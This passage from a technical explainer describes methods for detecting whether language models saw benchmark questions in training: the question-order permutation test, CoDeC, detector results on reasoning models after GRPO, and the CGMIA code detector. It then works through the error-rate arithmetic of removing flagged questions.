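1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the log-probability of the whole text.
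2. Shuffle the questions m times and calculate the log-probability of each version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are more probable than the published one, and calculate

p = (that count + 1) / (m + 1).

Suppose a model assigns a twelve-question quiz a log-probability of −1,412 in its published order. Of 99 shuffled versions, two are more probable, at −1,409 and −1,411. The p-value is then (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03.

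If the model did not depend on the quiz and every order of the questions was equally likely to be the published one, p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. A p of 0.03 does not mean there is a 97% chance that the model saw the quiz. A researcher who tests 20 clean models at the 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm.

The plain version needs many shuffles to reach very small p-values, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster one. It splits the benchmark into blocks, shuffles the questions within each, and measures how far the log-probability of each block's published order exceeds the average over its shuffles. If five blocks give differences of 1.2, 0.4, 2.0, −0.3 and 1.7, the mean is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.42, and a one-sided t-test gives p ≈ 0.04. This version has only an approximate guarantee and worked best with 10 to 20 blocks.

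The assumption about order is a problem for programming quizzes because lecturers often put easy questions first, group them by topic, or refer to an earlier program. A model could prefer such an order without having seen the quiz. MMLU appears to have this problem. The order test flagged 14 of its 57 subject files for GPT-2, which predates MMLU, or BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical texts. At the 5% threshold, 114 such tests should produce about six false alarms. Examiners can prevent the problem by shuffling the questions before publishing them.

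Oren and colleagues also planted ten test sets, each with 500 to 1,533 questions, in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The order test detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times and missed all three that appeared once. In another experiment, a set had to appear around four times to be detected. A forty-question quiz would give the order test much less data. The test also cannot detect questions that reached the training data one at a time, for instance from flashcards.

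### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector called Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC). It measures how a model's confidence in a question changes when the prompt also contains another question from the same set.

For each question x, the researcher calculates the average log-probability of its tokens alone, and again with the other question in front. The change is

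Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it.

CoDeC's score is the percentage of questions for which Δ is negative, meaning that the example lowered the model's confidence. An example from a set that is new to the model should help by showing the set's style and format, but one from a memorised set adds little and may disrupt the model's recall of the exact wording. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. Zawalski and colleagues found that 100 questions were enough for a stable estimate.

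| Data | Typical CoDeC score |
|---|---|
| Heavily represented in training | Near 100% |
| Unseen questions from a set the model was fine-tuned on | High |
| Unseen, but closely related to the training data or very varied | Up to about 60% |
| Most other unseen data | Below 20% |

In a test on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%. CoDeC's developers treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

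That figure measures detection on whole datasets, not single questions. It may also overstate detection accuracy, because the seen and unseen datasets differed in age and kind of text. The seen datasets included parts of large training collections, such as scientific papers, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, news and websites.

Zawalski and colleagues got better evidence by fine-tuning four models on chosen datasets, after which the CoDeC score rose above 90% in every case. This shows that CoDeC responds to heavy exposure late in training, but not how it would respond to a few copies of the data early in training.

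A Pythia model fine-tuned on part of MMLU also had high CoDeC scores for MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore cannot distinguish a model trained on a particular Python quiz from one trained on many others from the same source.

### Reasoning models after reinforcement learning

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (October 2025) tested ten detectors on models that reason step by step. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions, with worked answers from a stronger model, and held out the other half. They then trained the model on only clean questions using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

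Outsiders do not have the worked answers used in training, so the detectors used eight of the model's own replies to each question. In another experiment, the researchers contaminated four finished reasoning models as the last step of training. The table shows average AUROCs for some of the detectors, and the last column gives the range across the four models.

| Detector | After contamination | After GRPO | Contaminated as the last step |
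|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Average log-probability of all tokens | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Similarity of repeated replies | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Verbatim recall | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50–0.57 |

Reinforcement learning with GRPO weakened the contamination signal but left much of the score inflation. After GRPO, the contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, while a clean model given the same reinforcement learning averaged 40.5%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice set, the AUROC of the Min-K% detector fell from 0.70 to 0.61. With more GRPO, the AUROC of detectors that need no reference model fell close to 0.5, which is chance level.

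The detectors depend on the model being more confident in its answers to questions it saw in training. GRPO also made it more confident about unseen questions, so the gap narrowed. The researchers traced this mainly to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single answer can change the model in one step. The AUROC of the average log-probability fell by 14 points out of 100 with clipping and by 2 without it. Further fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the contamination.

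Contamination of a finished reasoning model was hard to detect for a similar reason. One model based on Llama 8B improved its score on the benchmarks from 48.4% to 60.1%, but it became more confident on seen and unseen questions alike. Most of these benchmarks are about mathematics, but the same could happen with Python questions if a model learns general methods from the worked answers. A low detector score is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model's developer kept a test out of its training data.

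### A detector for programming tasks

*Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CGMIA, a detector for benchmarks in which a model writes programs. The researchers fine-tune a stand-in, or shadow, model on some tasks and hold back others, then have it write five programs for each task. They train a classifier to tell seen from unseen tasks using whether the programs pass their tests, how closely they resemble the published solution, and the probability the model assigned to them. The classifier is then applied to programs written by the model under investigation.

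They tested this on eight sets of Python and Java tasks and four models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, planting some of the tasks themselves. The average AUROC was 0.89 to 0.95 when the shadow model was of the same type as the target. It fell to between 0.81 and 0.87 when the shadow model was of a different type, as it would usually be for a commercial model.

These results are much better than those for pretraining data, but the exposure was also much heavier. Fine-tuning exposed the target models to the planted tasks about ten times, and at least five times in every variation. The classifier had also been trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks.

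The team then tested CGMIA on StarCoder, whose training data outsiders can search. CGMIA identified over 65% of the 108 APPS problems that Zhou and colleagues had found in that data. But its average precision on StarCoder across the eight task sets was 0.67, so about a third of the tasks it flagged were false alarms.

CGMIA does not apply directly to multiple-choice questions, because an answer letter cannot be more or less similar to a published solution. A researcher could remove the options from some questions and ask the model for code, but would have to validate the detector again on that format.

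### Commercial models

The choice of detector depends on which token probabilities a researcher can get. Min-K%, the order test and CoDeC need the probability of every token in the question itself. A researcher can calculate these for any model with downloadable weights. Zhao and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google offer interfaces that return probabilities for the tokens a model generates. Those probabilities are enough for CGMIA, but not for the other three detectors in their standard form.

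If an interface returns no probabilities, only methods based on written replies can be used. These include the probes for hidden options and original wording, and the method of comparing repeated replies, which performed close to chance on reasoning models. CGMIA could also run without its probability feature. In one experiment, a version that used only the content of the programs beat an older detector but did worse than the full version.

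### Error rates on 500 questions

Suppose a model saw 100 of 500 questions in training. A researcher sets a detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of the unseen questions, or 20 of the 400. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how many of the 100 seen questions the detector will find.

| AUROC | Seen questions found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 400 | Flagged questions that were seen |
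|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 24 | 20 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 75 | 20 | 79% |

If a detector scored 0.60, a level the detectors rarely reached on ordinary pretraining data, two-thirds of the questions it flagged would be false alarms. Removing every flagged question would leave 470, of which 90 would still be in the training data. If exposure raised accuracy on such questions by 30 points, the removal would reduce the inflation in the overall score only from 6 points to 5.7. Even with a detector that scored 0.95, about 2 points would remain.

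A detector too weak to classify single questions may still work on a whole set. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only when researchers pool many documents. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.55 means seen questions score 0.18 standard deviations higher on average than unseen ones. If a model saw all 500 published questions, comparing them with 500 matched unpublished ones would give a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

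If the model saw only a fifth of the published questions, the difference between published and unpublished questions would shrink to about 0.6 standard errors, too small to distinguish from noise. The comparison also needs 500 unpublished questions that closely match the published ones. A difference in style of only 0.18 standard deviations would produce the same result as exposure to the entire test.
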